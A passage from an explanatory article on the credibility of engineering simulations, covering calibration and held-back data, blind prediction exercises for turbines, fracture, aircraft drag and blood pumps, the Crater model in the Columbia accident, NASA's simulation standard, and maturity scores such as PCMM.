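The result is encouraging but comes from a single data set, which the researchers modified before publication to protect a company's secrets. The paper's simulated examples, where the true values are known, favour the new method even more strongly. But in each example the true value is at the exact middle of the range the method searches, so a method biased towards the middle would also have done well. The mirror comparison also leaves out modular fitting and corrections inside the equations.

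Modular fitting or the original framework is probably enough for an engineer who needs only predictions between tested conditions. If she needs the parameter itself, or a prediction outside those conditions, every remedy that relies on the same measurements requires an assumption that she cannot check against them. Putting a correction inside the equations at least makes that assumption a physical claim, which other engineers can dispute or test separately.

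### Why fitted data cannot validate the model

Fitting a model to data partly guarantees that it will agree with those data. In the extreme case, where the discrepancy term is unconstrained, every measurement can be reproduced with any value of θ, so the match is no evidence of whether the model is right.

The problem remains, in a milder form, even when the model has exactly the right equations. Suppose the measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, and an engineer fits p parameters to n measurements. If the output is linear in the parameters, the average squared differences are

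- σ²(1 − p/n) for the measurements she fitted
- σ²(1 + p/n) for new measurements under the same conditions

With four parameters and eight measurements, the typical difference between model and measurement is 0.71σ for the fitted data and 1.22σ for new data. The difference for the fitted data is smaller than the measurement error, σ, because fitting has partly matched the parameters to the noise. If the model is wrong, the difference can be far larger under new conditions. The least-squares line for the simple machine misses the four fitted points by about 0.06 units of work, but at an effort of 10 it is off by 1.25.

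Calibration also affects ASME's comparison error E. It brings the simulation closer to the measurements it is compared with, so the errors in the simulation and the measurements are no longer independent, and a small E no longer shows that the model error is small.

Engineers therefore hold some measurements back to test the model. If they pick them at random, most will have close neighbours among the fitted data and will test only interpolation. The engineer's Gaussian process would pass such a test at an effort of 2.5 and still fail at 20. Li and Xiong instead held back all the hottest mirrors, which is closer to how somebody would use the model.

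Held-back data also stop being an independent test once they influence the model, as happened when the hydrologists criticised by Oreskes and colleagues retuned their models after a failed test. Using the data to choose a method has a similar effect. If an engineer tries all five methods on the hot mirrors and keeps the one with an error of 0.011, that figure tends to understate the method's true error, and she needs to test it on new mirrors to find out how accurate it is.

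## How accurate are simulations when the answer is withheld?

Roy and Oberkampf want validation comparisons to be blind, so that analysts can't fit their models to the measured results. Several organisations have run blind comparisons with many teams. They give every team the same description of the hardware and test conditions, and release the measurements only after the teams have submitted their predictions.

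In a blind test, each team has to choose a mesh, pick material data and decide what to leave out, as it would in real design work, so the error reflects these decisions as well as the model. Bad results also become public, whereas developers who test their own model can leave a poor comparison unpublished. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues observe in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that engineers rarely validate computational mechanics methods against problems with an unknown outcome.

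### A wind turbine in a very large tunnel

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a research turbine with a 10-metre rotor into a NASA wind tunnel measuring 24 by 37 metres. Thirty experts from 18 organisations then used 19 modelling tools to predict its behaviour in 20 cases. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) compares the predictions with the measurements. The table gives the lowest and highest predictions as percentages of the measured value when the wind blew straight at the rotor.

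| Air flow over the blades | Power | Bending of the blade |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | 25 to 175% | 85 to 150% |
| Stalled | 30 to 275% | 60 to 125% |

Modellers knew that stall, which occurs when the air no longer follows a blade's surface, was hard to predict. The first row surprised them because no part of the blade stalls at a wind speed of 7 metres per second, and they had expected their tools to agree there. Experimental error was an unlikely explanation. The tunnel kept the wind speed within 0.25 percent of its nominal value, the team recalibrated the blades' pressure sensors every half hour, and pressure readings taken a week apart were almost identical.

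The participants suspected that their own use of the aerofoil data contributed to the errors. Many of the tools divide a blade into short strips and look up the lift and drag of each strip in tables measured on wing sections that don't rotate. NREL supplied several such data sets for the same blade profile. Each modeller chose one or combined several, then used experience and intuition to correct the values for rotation. NREL left these decisions open on purpose because designers face them too. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of tool and user, and Simms and colleagues did not try to divide the error between them.

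Three of the organisations used the same aerodynamics package, AeroDyn, so their results could have shown how much predictions vary between users of the same software. But NREL had agreed to publish the predictions anonymously to spare participants embarrassment, so readers can't tell which curves came from those three.

Some of the predictions that looked good were right by accident. A model could overestimate the force on one part of the blade, underestimate it on another, and still give the correct total. A designer who relied on that total would predict the power correctly but put material in the wrong places.

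One simulation did much better than the rest. It solved the three-dimensional flow equations around the blades and predicted the forces along them well, even in deep stall. But each case took days of computing, and it could handle only the simplest ones. Its author also reported getting poor results with some other aerofoils, so its success here is weak evidence of how it would do on the next turbine.

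NREL plotted every prediction as a single line with no uncertainty band. The measurement often lay near the average of all the predictions, but an engineer who runs only one code doesn't have that average.

These figures are about 25 years old. NREL (2000) had planned a second, calibrated phase after the blind one, and other groups have since run blind tests. In one, five groups predicted the flow past two model turbines standing three rotor diameters apart. They predicted the power and thrust reasonably well, but their predictions of the turbulence behind the turbines remained very uncertain. More recently, the European project TWEET-IE has set up a similar campaign with pairs of model turbines in Munich and Athens. It begins with an open comparison, in which modellers can see the data, and then tests methods of controlling the wake.

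### Tearing metal

In Sandia's fracture challenges, teams predict when and where a part made of ductile metal, which stretches before it breaks, will tear. They receive test data for the metal and a drawing of the part, which they have not seen before. Thirteen teams entered the first challenge, and their predictions varied widely.

For the second, in 2014, fourteen teams predicted how a sheet of titanium alloy would tear under slow and faster loading. They had to give the path of the crack, the peak force and the displacement at which the crack would start. Three laboratories tested the sheets independently, which made it possible to tell scatter in the metal from a fault in one laboratory's set-up. Boyce and his fellow organisers traced errors to several causes:

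- Teams were inconsistent in how they represented the grips and pins that held the sheet, which is an error in the inputs.
- Faster loading heats the metal as it deforms, and the models needed to include this heating, which is a matter of physics.
- Teams had trouble calibrating their models from the limited data that a real project would supply.

A finer mesh would have corrected none of these.

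The third challenge used a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. All 21 teams correctly predicted where the crack would start and its general path. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that they also generally predicted deformation and failure better than teams in the earlier challenges, which used different parts. The organisers take this as a sign that the models had matured and that teams had learned from the earlier rounds.

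That is plausible, but the three challenges used different metals and shapes, so their results don't form a clean trend. The holes in the printed bar concentrate stress so strongly that they largely determine where the bar breaks. The teams also had a lot of data, including X-ray scans of the actual specimens, which a designer wouldn't have when estimating the strength of a part that hasn't been built.

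### Drag on an airliner

The AIAA has run workshops on predicting aircraft drag since 2001, but the measurements were often already public. The organisers chose the first aircraft shape partly because data from three wind tunnels were available for it. The workshops are therefore better evidence of how much competent teams disagree on the same problem than of how accurate their simulations are when the answer is withheld.

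Eighteen participants submitted 38 solutions from 13 codes to the first workshop. At a fixed lift, the predicted drag spanned 270 counts, where a count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient. An airliner shape like this one has a drag of roughly 300 counts, so the spread was nearly as large as the drag itself. The engineers who started the workshop series had expected simulations to scatter less than wind-tunnel measurements. The organisers had not required anyone to refine the mesh, so it is hard to say how much of the spread was numerical error.

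By the seventh workshop, in 2022, they did require it. Tinoco and Keye's *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* summarises 33 sets of results from 18 teams. The teams used up to six meshes, from about 5 million cells to more than 200 million. With very few exceptions, the predicted drag changed from mesh to mesh as Richardson extrapolation assumes. Neither the type of mesh nor the turbulence model, which approximates the effect of small eddies, clearly affected the predictions while the air mostly followed the wing's surface. Tinoco and Keye call the agreement with measured drag generally favourable.

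The disagreement is now mainly about the pitching moment, the tendency of the air to turn the nose up or down. As the wing tilts further into the flow, the shock wave above it makes the air separate, and at some angle the moment changes abruptly. Predicting this change, called pitch break, matters for safety. In the sixth workshop, only five solutions matched the test data beyond pitch break, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII* (2024).

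Tinoco and Keye shifted every solution to agree with the experiment at a lift coefficient of 0.53. The shifted solutions stayed essentially identical up to about 0.57, then diverged as the separated region grew. At the steepest angle, 4.25 degrees, the predicted lift coefficients spanned 0.05, a tenth of the design value, and the moment coefficients spanned 0.043.

They attribute this spread to differences in where each simulation places the shock. The simulations as a group also put too much lift near the rear edge of the outer wing, which makes the predicted moment too strongly nose-down. Tinoco and Keye rule out the wing's geometry as the cause but have no explanation yet. Part of the gap may come from the support that holds the model in the tunnel, and they want a new study of its effect.

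The shared error matters for anyone who uses the scatter between codes as an uncertainty band. If every simulation has the same fault, the predictions can lie close together while the measurement falls outside their range.

The choice of turbulence model doesn't fully explain which solutions did well. About half of the submissions used versions of the same model, and these included most of the solutions that best followed the measured moment, usually on structured meshes. But the organisers also noted many outliers. Tinoco and Keye can't explain why a few solutions matched the tests very well at high angles, since the simulations were steady and the flow in the tunnel was unsteady.

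The good results for drag may not carry over to an unfamiliar aircraft. The workshops have used the same basic shape since 2009, and specialists have spent decades working out how to mesh simple wings and bodies. Tinoco and Keye say this is why meshes that adapt to the flow brought little benefit in 2022, and they expect these meshes to be more useful for shapes engineers have less experience with.

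The next round is partly an attempt to find out why the codes disagree. At AIAA's *DPW-8/AePW-4 Mini Workshop* (2025), participants compared preliminary results for a two-dimensional aerofoil, a case simple enough to narrow down the causes, before moving on to a wing with a body and tail. AIAA scheduled the full workshop for June 2026 and named one working group "Source of Scatter".

### Blood in a nozzle and a pump

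The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised two blind studies of flows like those in medical devices. In the first, published in 2012, 28 groups predicted the flow through a nozzle with a narrow throat that opens suddenly into a wider tube. Their predictions differed most beyond this opening, where the jet from the throat breaks up into turbulence.

The second, published in 2023, collected 24 submissions for a small centrifugal blood pump. Several groups predicted the pressure the pump produces correctly under every operating condition. Fewer got the velocities right everywhere, and the flow in the widening outlet passage was particularly hard to predict. Eight groups also predicted haemolysis, the damage to red blood cells that releases haemoglobin into the plasma. Only one predicted the amount correctly under most conditions, although most could tell which conditions would do more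 damage. No group was accurate for all three quantities under all conditions.

A model that predicts this pump's pressure correctly may still be wrong about haemolysis, which can harm the patient. A manufacturer could easily miss this, because pressure is the easiest of the three quantities to measure and so the natural one to use for validation.

### What accuracy to expect

| Kind of problem | Exercise | Result |
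|---|---|---|
| Drag near cruise, familiar shape | AIAA, 2022 | Generally good agreement |
| Pitching moment with separated flow | AIAA, 2022 | Wide spread and a shared bias |
| Turbine power, attached flow | NREL, 2000 | Wrong by up to 75% |
| Turbine power, stalled flow | NREL, 2000 | From less than a third to almost three times the measured value |
| Where a metal part tears | Sandia, third challenge | All 21 teams correct |
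| Pressure in a blood pump | FDA, 2023 | Several teams correct throughout |
| Amount of haemolysis | FDA, 2023 | One team in eight correct under most conditions |

The accuracy of engineering simulations varies too much with the problem and the quantity predicted to be given as a single percentage. Codes that agree on a smooth flow disagree once it separates, and a total such as pressure or drag is usually easier to predict than its distribution. Simulations also tend to predict differences between cases more reliably than absolute values. This held for haemolysis, and in the 2022 drag workshop the simulations correctly predicted how drag changes with flow conditions. An engineer can therefore often use a simulation to choose between two designs even when it isn't accurate enough to check a design against a limit.

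The gap between the highest and lowest prediction grows with the number of entries, even if the teams are equally good. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range of 38 solutions will on average be almost twice that of five. A single careless entry can also account for most of the range, so the spread in 2001 is a better guide to the risk of picking a bad prediction than to the typical prediction.

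The participants are not a random sample of engineers either. *Assessing ductile rupture predictions through the sandia fracture challenges* (2017) describes the teams as volunteers with expertise in computational mechanics, so they probably know more than the average user of a commercial package. But many of NREL's participants worked unpaid, for hours to weeks, and a company with a product at stake might well check its results more thoroughly. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

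Organisers also choose problems that fit in a laboratory and give nearly the same result when repeated. They look for difficult cases, which makes predictions less accurate than in routine work, but they also measure the inputs unusually well, which has the opposite effect. NREL's 20 cases used less than 1 percent of the data from its wind-tunnel test.

The largest gap is that none of these exercises tested predictions of rare events. They compared predictions with what a turbine, a wing, a pump or a few metal specimens did under set conditions. To check a predicted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, experimenters would have to test tens of thousands of nominally identical parts.

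## What did NASA change after the loss of Columbia?

In January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit with seven astronauts aboard, engineers had about a week to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged it. They relied on a model called Crater, which they used far outside the conditions it had been tested under. NASA later wrote a standard for simulations, partly because of the loss of Columbia and its crew.

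About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Ceramic tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle composite, protected the leading edge.

### A formula fitted to small debris

Crater was a single equation for the depth p to which a projectile penetrates a tile:

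p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density, V is its speed perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966, during the Apollo programme, to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the shuttle's tiles, and they normally used it to judge whether ice falling off the tank threatened a launch.

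The table compares Crater's tested range with the foam that hit Columbia.

| | Crater's tested range | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | Up to 49 cm³ | About 20,000 cm³ |
| Diameter | 1 to 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 16 to 48 kg/m³ | 38 kg/m³ |
| Speed | Up to 247 m/s | About 213 m/s |
| Target | Single tiles of one type | Groups of tiles of two types |

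The foam's shape, density and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was about 400 times that of the largest test projectile. During the flight, the team overestimated the volume and believed the ratio was 640. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody thought they could hit the shuttle.

If shape, density and speed stay the same, the equation makes the depth proportional to the projectile's length, so a piece with 400 times the volume would go about 7.4 times as deep. That may be true of real tiles, but tests with small projectiles can't show it.

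### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers thought the real damage would be less severe for two reasons. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made. It also ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, told NASA that Crater was "designed to be conservative".

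The first reason was an extrapolation, because the tests showed that Crater exaggerated damage only for small debris. The team warned on one of its slides that once foam had broken through a tile's coating, small increases in energy could cause much more damage. The model did omit the dense layer, which was the second reason, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of this size.

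The team then calculated how re-entry would heat the damaged wing. In one case, near the landing-gear door, they assumed a gouge about 18 cm wide and 76 cm long that stopped at the dense layer. They predicted some structural damage but no burn-through. However careful the heating calculation was, this prediction depended on the assumption that the gouge went no deeper than the dense layer.

For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice 2.2 cm across and 9.5 cm long. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not penetrate because foam is much less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did not analyze the panels further.

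The foam's low density was not enough to rule out a broken panel. Ice is about 24 times as dense as this foam, but the piece of foam had more than 500 times the volume of the ice test cylinder. It therefore weighed about 22 times as much, and at the same speed it would carry about 22 times the energy. This rough calculation doesn't prove that the foam would break a panel, because foam is softer than ice and spreads the blow over a larger area.

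### How the uncertainty disappeared

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers briefed a NASA manager. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had struck and that they had used Crater far outside its test data. However, they wrote in the title of one slide that the test data indicated "conservatism". The last line of that slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests.

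An hour later, the manager summarised the findings from memory or notes to the team in charge of the mission, without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, which are all inputs to the model. He did not tell them how far outside its test data the model was being used, which made the model itself uncertain. He also said there would be no safety issue if the foam had hit the carbon panels. The chair concluded that the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and the minutes left out the foam strike.

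Better communication might not have been enough. Senior managers said on 17 January, before any analysis started, that the strike was not a safety issue. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, which could have replaced much of the guesswork about the damage, but managers cancelled a request for them on 22 January. In effect, the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although nobody had been required to prove that it was safe. They believed they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was.

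Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing everyone on board.

### The test on the wing panel

The investigators used a nitrogen gun to fire foam at real wing panels taken from other shuttles. The first shot, at panel 6, made a crack 14 cm long, which alone would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. By then, the wreckage and sensor data pointed to panel 8. On 7 July 2003, they fired a 0.76 kg block at that panel at 237 m/s, which made a hole of about 41 by 43 cm. Within a week, the investigators released what Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) calls a definitive scenario of the accident.

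The second shot showed that foam could destroy a panel, contrary to what the team had judged in January. The shots differed in the panel, the angle and the block's orientation, so the results also show how much the damage depended on such details. Even the investigators' more advanced models had overestimated the stress at which a rib of panel 6 would fail.

Neither shot tested Crater, which predicted damage to tiles. The foam that fatally damaged Columbia hit a carbon panel, so the accident does not show whether Crater's alarming prediction for the tiles was right. The investigators concluded that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing debris damage, and recommended validated, physics-based models.

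### From the accident to a standard

In 2004, NASA published *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, a report on what the accident investigation meant for the rest of the agency. The foreword to NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) says that NASA developed the standard in response to Action 4 of that report and also took into account related findings of the accident board. An interim version of the standard came out almost four years after the accident.

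| Date | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Interim standard | First version |
| July 2008 | Baseline standard | First full release |
| July 2016 | Revision A | New structure, with more on criticality, credibility and risk |
| March 2024 | Revision B | Separate assessments of the model and of its results; a required risk assessment; a record of known defects |
| February 2026 | Revised handbook | Guidance on applying revision B, including to AI models |

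The handbook first appeared in 2013. It suggests ways to meet the requirements but adds none of its own.

### What revision B requires

Revision B has 43 requirements. Three require a team to verify the model, validate it, and either stay within its permitted uses or attach a warning. Nine concern reports to decision makers, and the other 31 concern records, plans, data and guidance that the team must keep. Some of the activities that must be recorded are optional. For example, a team doesn't have to hold a technical review, but if it does, it must record the results.

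The team starts by recording the intended use and assessing the model's criticality. Criticality combines the consequences of the decision with the model's influence on it. NASA applies the standard to every model that supports a critical decision, which is one that may significantly affect human safety or the success of the mission. The decision about Columbia clearly met this definition. Cancelling the photographs also made Crater more critical, because it left the managers with less evidence from other sources.

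When development ends, the team records the model's permissible uses. These follow from its intended use, its assumptions, the limits beyond which it does not work, and its domains of verification and validation. Anyone who later wants to use the model has to compare the proposed use with that record and say whether the model is appropriate. For Crater, the permissible use might have been foam or ice of up to 49 cm³ hitting single tiles. An engineer could then have seen immediately that the proposed use was outside it.

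NASA doesn't forbid such a use. It requires the team to attach a warning, called a placard, stating which limit the use exceeds, by how much, and what this may do to the results. A placard for Crater might have read:

*Debris volume is 640 times the largest tested. The error in the predicted depth is unknown and may be large in either direction.*

This seems the most useful requirement for a case like Columbia's. In 2003 the team reported the difference in volume, but on a slide whose title gave the opposite impression. The standard would have required an explicit warning in the report to the managers. The record of permissible uses would also have existed before the flight, when nobody was under pressure to reach a particular answer.

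When a team reports results to decision makers, it has to include:

- an estimate of the uncertainty, as numbers or in words, or a clear statement that none is available
- warnings about failed acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, unresolved defects and unfavourable use assessments
- the outcomes of the two credibility assessments
- the findings of any technical reviews
- the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model
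- the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting them

The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had doubts about applying it to this piece of foam. Under revision B, the report would have to cover his experience, but NASA only recommends including dissenting technical opinions, so his doubts would be less certain to reach a manager.

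A team can also easily meet the uncertainty requirement without learning much, by stating that it has no estimate. That is still better than saying nothing, because a manager who reads the statement knows that the simulation's result may be badly wrong.

### Eleven factors and five levels

Earlier editions had a single credibility assessment. Revision B splits it into a capability assessment, which covers the model as developed, and a results assessment, which covers a particular use of the model.

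| Assessment | Factor | What the team considers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | Where the data used to build the model came from, and what happened to them on the way |
| Capability | Verification | Whether the model does what its design specifies, with small enough numerical error |
| Capability | Validation | How well its results agree with a referent |
| Capability | Development technical review | Who examined the model, and what they found |
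| Capability | Development process and product management | How the team controlled changes and versions |
| Results | Use assessment | Whether the proposed use is within the permissible uses |
| Results | Input pedigree | Where the inputs for this analysis came from |
| Results | Uncertainty characterisation | Which uncertainties the team identified, and how it described them |
| Results | Results robustness | Whether small changes in the inputs change the answer much |
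| Results | Use and analysis technical review | Who examined this analysis |
| Results | Use process and product management | How the team controlled the work |

The separation suits Crater's case. Crater's capability was the same in January 2003 as on earlier flights, when engineers used it for small pieces of ice, but its use had changed. A good record from those flights could have hidden the problem, whereas a results assessment has to consider the use on its own.

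Each factor receives a level from 0 to 4. The next table outlines the levels for validation and illustrates what each might have meant for a model of foam hitting tiles.

| Level | Evidence of validation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too little for level 1 | An equation nobody has compared with anything |
| 1 | The underlying concept fits the problem and agrees with available knowledge | The equation follows accepted theories of impact |
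| 2 | The main outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system | Foam fired at single tiles |
| 3 | The main outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment | Foam fired at a section of a shuttle wing |
| 4 | All outputs agree with data from the real system across its full range of operation, in its real environment | Measured damage from debris of every relevant size and speed in flight |

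These levels apply to a stated use. Crater's tests might have justified level 2 for small debris, but even level 1 would have been hard to defend for the foam that hit Columbia.

Level 4 is rare because engineers can seldom observe everything a system does. NASA's handbook gives the space station's solar-array model as an example because engineers could check it in orbit, even though its geometry is simplified. Level 4 therefore requires a model to agree with the real system throughout the operating range, but not to include every physical detail.

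A model of a spacecraft that has never flown can't reach level 4, because there are no flight data to compare it with. NASA has to decide whether to let that spacecraft fly based on weaker evidence, mostly from ground tests and similar vehicles. Requiring level 4 for every critical decision would rule out simulations for first flights.

A level also doesn't show how large the error is. If one programme accepts an error of 10 percent in the solar-array current and another accepts 1 percent, both can report that their model agrees with the data. A manager needs the acceptance criterion and the measured error as well as the level.

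### What the standard leaves to each programme

NASA requires teams to determine and report the levels but sets no minimum for any of them and no general limit on error. Each team must record its own acceptance criteria and minimum levels, then report any gap between those minimums and the levels it reached. A NASA official called the delegated Technical Authority must ensure that the criteria are appropriate.

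The standard sets no minimum scores because the tolerable error depends on how the model is used. A model can therefore comply with the standard and still score poorly on every factor, provided the team reports the poor scores openly. Compliance means that certain information exists, but a manager still has to decide whether the model is good enough.

The standard binds a programme only if the programme's own directives or a contract cite it. NASA highly recommends it for simulations that support critical decisions about designing, building or flying its systems. A programme that adopts the standard can drop or change individual requirements if the Technical Authority approves. An appendix includes a table for marking whether each requirement applies.

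Public evidence is hard to find on how many programmes cite the standard, which requirements they drop, or how often a poor score has changed a decision. NASA has published four versions over two decades, but these don't show how often its engineers follow the standard. Finding out whether it has made flights safer would require comparing decisions made with and without it.

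## Can the trustworthiness of a simulation be scored?

NASA's levels summarize the evidence behind a simulation as numbers that a manager can take in at a glance. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), engineers at Sandia, published their own scale in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, after NASA's interim standard but before its first full release. They rejected two claims they had often heard from colleagues, that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better and that a sufficiently trusted scientist's results need no further support. They had also tried existing scales for software development and technology readiness, but found it unclear what the scores meant or how to use them.

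### Six elements and four levels

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) scores each of six elements of a simulation effort separately for maturity, meaning how complete and rigorous the work is.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Little resemblance to the real system | All components as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material models | Formulas that are unknown or purely fitted to data | Physics-based models, fully coupled, with minimal calibration |
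| Code verification | Minimal software testing | Measured order of accuracy for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Numerical error small for all important outputs |
| Validation | Few comparisons with experiment, if any | Comparisons for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single runs with fixed inputs | Full treatment of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty |

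In general, level 1 means that the team has assessed its work informally, and level 2 that it has done some formal assessment. Level 3 also requires independent reviewers. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and an assessor can give 1.5 to a team that has met only half the requirements for level 2. Level 0 may be enough for a first look at a concept, while level 3 suits decisions that rest mainly on simulation rather than on tests of the complete system.

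Oberkampf and colleagues want someone with detailed knowledge of an element to score it, and that person will often belong to the team that did the work. They ask assessors to record the actual state of the work, even if a higher score would "look good" in a programme review.

Suppose a steel bracket holds a cooling pipe above a place where a fire could start. Engineers simulate how far the bracket will sag after 30 minutes of fire.

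| Element | What the team did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Copied the plates from the drawings but treated the bolts as perfectly rigid | 1 |
| Physics and material models | Calculated the heating, then used the temperatures to calculate the sag, with steel properties fitted to laboratory tests; a colleague reviewed the models | 2 |
| Code verification | Used a commercial code that its developers test regularly, with a few benchmark comparisons | 1 |
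| Solution verification | Ran a single mesh | 0 |
| Validation | Made blind predictions for steel samples and whole brackets in a well-instrumented furnace; outside experts reviewed the comparison | 2, reduced from 3 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Ran 50 cases with random fire temperatures and steel strengths, without separating variability from ignorance | 1 |

The validation work would deserve a 3 on its own, but it gets a 2 because the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, which is 0 here. The rule exists because a team that doesn't know its numerical error can't tell why its results match the experiment. For example, the falling-ball program with coarse time steps matched a real basketball only because two errors cancelled. If the bracket team refines its mesh and repeats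 the furnace comparison, solution verification can rise to 1 and validation to 3.

### What a higher score means

The validation score rates how thoroughly a team compared its model with experiments, and a poor match does not lower it. If the simulation underestimated the sag by 30 percent in every furnace test, validation could still score 3. For solution verification, however, levels 2 and 3 require the numerical error to be small.

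Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly took a rising score to mean that the predictions had become more accurate. In their counterexample, a team starts to vary its inputs and discovers that differences in weld strength greatly affect the result. Its score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1, although the prediction is no more accurate. The decision maker now knows about an uncertainty that nobody had reported.

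The scale also excludes accuracy requirements, because these change with the budget, the schedule and the decision maker's tolerance for risk. The project team decides separately which level it needs for each element, then compares those levels with the scores. The scores don't show whether the product is safe, since an accurate simulation may predict that the bracket will fail.

### One level or many scores

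German industry has recently taken a different approach. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper by Bosch, ZF and the consultancy UNITY, starts from the purpose of the simulation and assigns it one of four levels:

1. comparing design alternatives
2. making quantitative predictions before the first physical tests
3. evaluating a design with fewer physical tests
4. replacing physical tests of the corresponding requirements

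Each level has minimum requirements for process maturity, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. The white paper leaves a fourth factor, staff qualifications, to each company. For level 3, engineers need statistical evidence that the model is accurate over the product's main working range. For level 4, the evidence has to cover the full range, and engineers also have to analyse how the most relevant uncertainties affect the results.

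The white paper describes a company that had simulated an overload on a steering system but ran a physical test anyway. The simulation report had not stated whether the design met the requirement. For this reason, prostep ivip wants managers to receive something close to a "pass" or "fail", without having to interpret complex plots.

| | PCMM | NASA | prostep ivip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Six elements of the simulation effort | Eleven factors covering the model and its use | Fitness for one of four purposes |
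| Levels | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Record-keeping | Not scored | Scored | Part of process maturity |
| Where the required level comes from | The project | The programme | The purpose of the simulation |
| Combining scores | Advised against | Reports each factor separately | Gives one overall level |

A single level is easier to use, and because each factor has its own minimum, good validation can't make up for poor verification. But each company decides how to meet the minimums and which purpose a given product risk implies. Two suppliers could therefore claim level 3 on quite different evidence, which would undermine the scheme's aim of giving companies a common language.

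### Why averages mislead

The bracket simulation's six scores average 1.17. A second simulation that scores 1 on every element averages 1.00, so the first looks better, even though nobody knows its numerical error.

That ranking also depends on how we number the levels. The scale is ordinal, meaning level 2 is better than level 1 but not by any defined amount. The step from 0 to 1 could reasonably count for more than the others, because at level 0 there is hardly any evidence. If we number the levels 0, 3, 4 and 5, they stay in the same order, but the bracket simulation now averages 2.8 and the other one 3.0.

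Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against combining scores. They compare averaging the six elements to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. But they accept that managers will demand a summary, and suggest always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example of four subsystems with 24 scores, these are 0, 1.1 and 2.0. A manager can see from the zero that something is missing, but she has to look at the full table to find out that one subsystem scored 0 for code verification and another scored 0 for solution verification.

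The lowest score can also mislead, because the parts of a simulation don't all affect a prediction equally. Rough geometry may hardly change the predicted sag of a bracket, while an untested material model could make the prediction useless.

### Credible work and reliable predictions

Barna Szabó, of the firm Engineering Software Research and Development, objects to relying on this kind of assessment at all. He distinguishes credibility, which rests on evidence that a team carried out the appropriate activities, from reliability, which is how accurately a simulation predicts a particular quantity of interest. A spacecraft engineer, for example, may need to know every margin of safety to within 3 percent. NASA's levels rank the maturity of the process but don't measure the error in a predicted margin, so Szabó argues that complying with the standards can create an "illusion of trustworthiness".

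He is right about the scores, and Oberkampf and colleagues say much the same about theirs. But the standards contain more than scores. ASME's V&V 20 gives a range for the model error, and NASA requires either an estimate of the uncertainty or a statement that no estimate exists.

An error estimate also needs evidence behind it. Suppose two teams report that their predicted sag is accurate to within 10 percent, but one relies on furnace tests and three meshes while the other relies on its own judgement. A manager should trust the first team's figure far more, and she could see the difference in the scores. The scores seem most useful as a supplement to the error estimate, and they cannot replace it.

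### Whether assessors agree

Six years after the first version, Sandia reviewed how its staff were using the PCMM. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that even specialists could interpret some level descriptions in several ways. Some assessments came from one analyst filling in the table quickly, and others from a team that met several times to reach a consensus. The 2007 report is also inconsistent about level 2, since its summary calls for some review by an external group while its main text accepts an internal one.

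Sandia's reviewers rewrote the descriptions and trained a pool of specialists. They also recommended that each assessment team include an analyst, a code developer, an experimentalist, a customer and a PCMM specialist. When team members can't agree on a score, the revised charts show the lowest, middle and highest values. This is useful because a manager can see the disagreement and ask what caused it.

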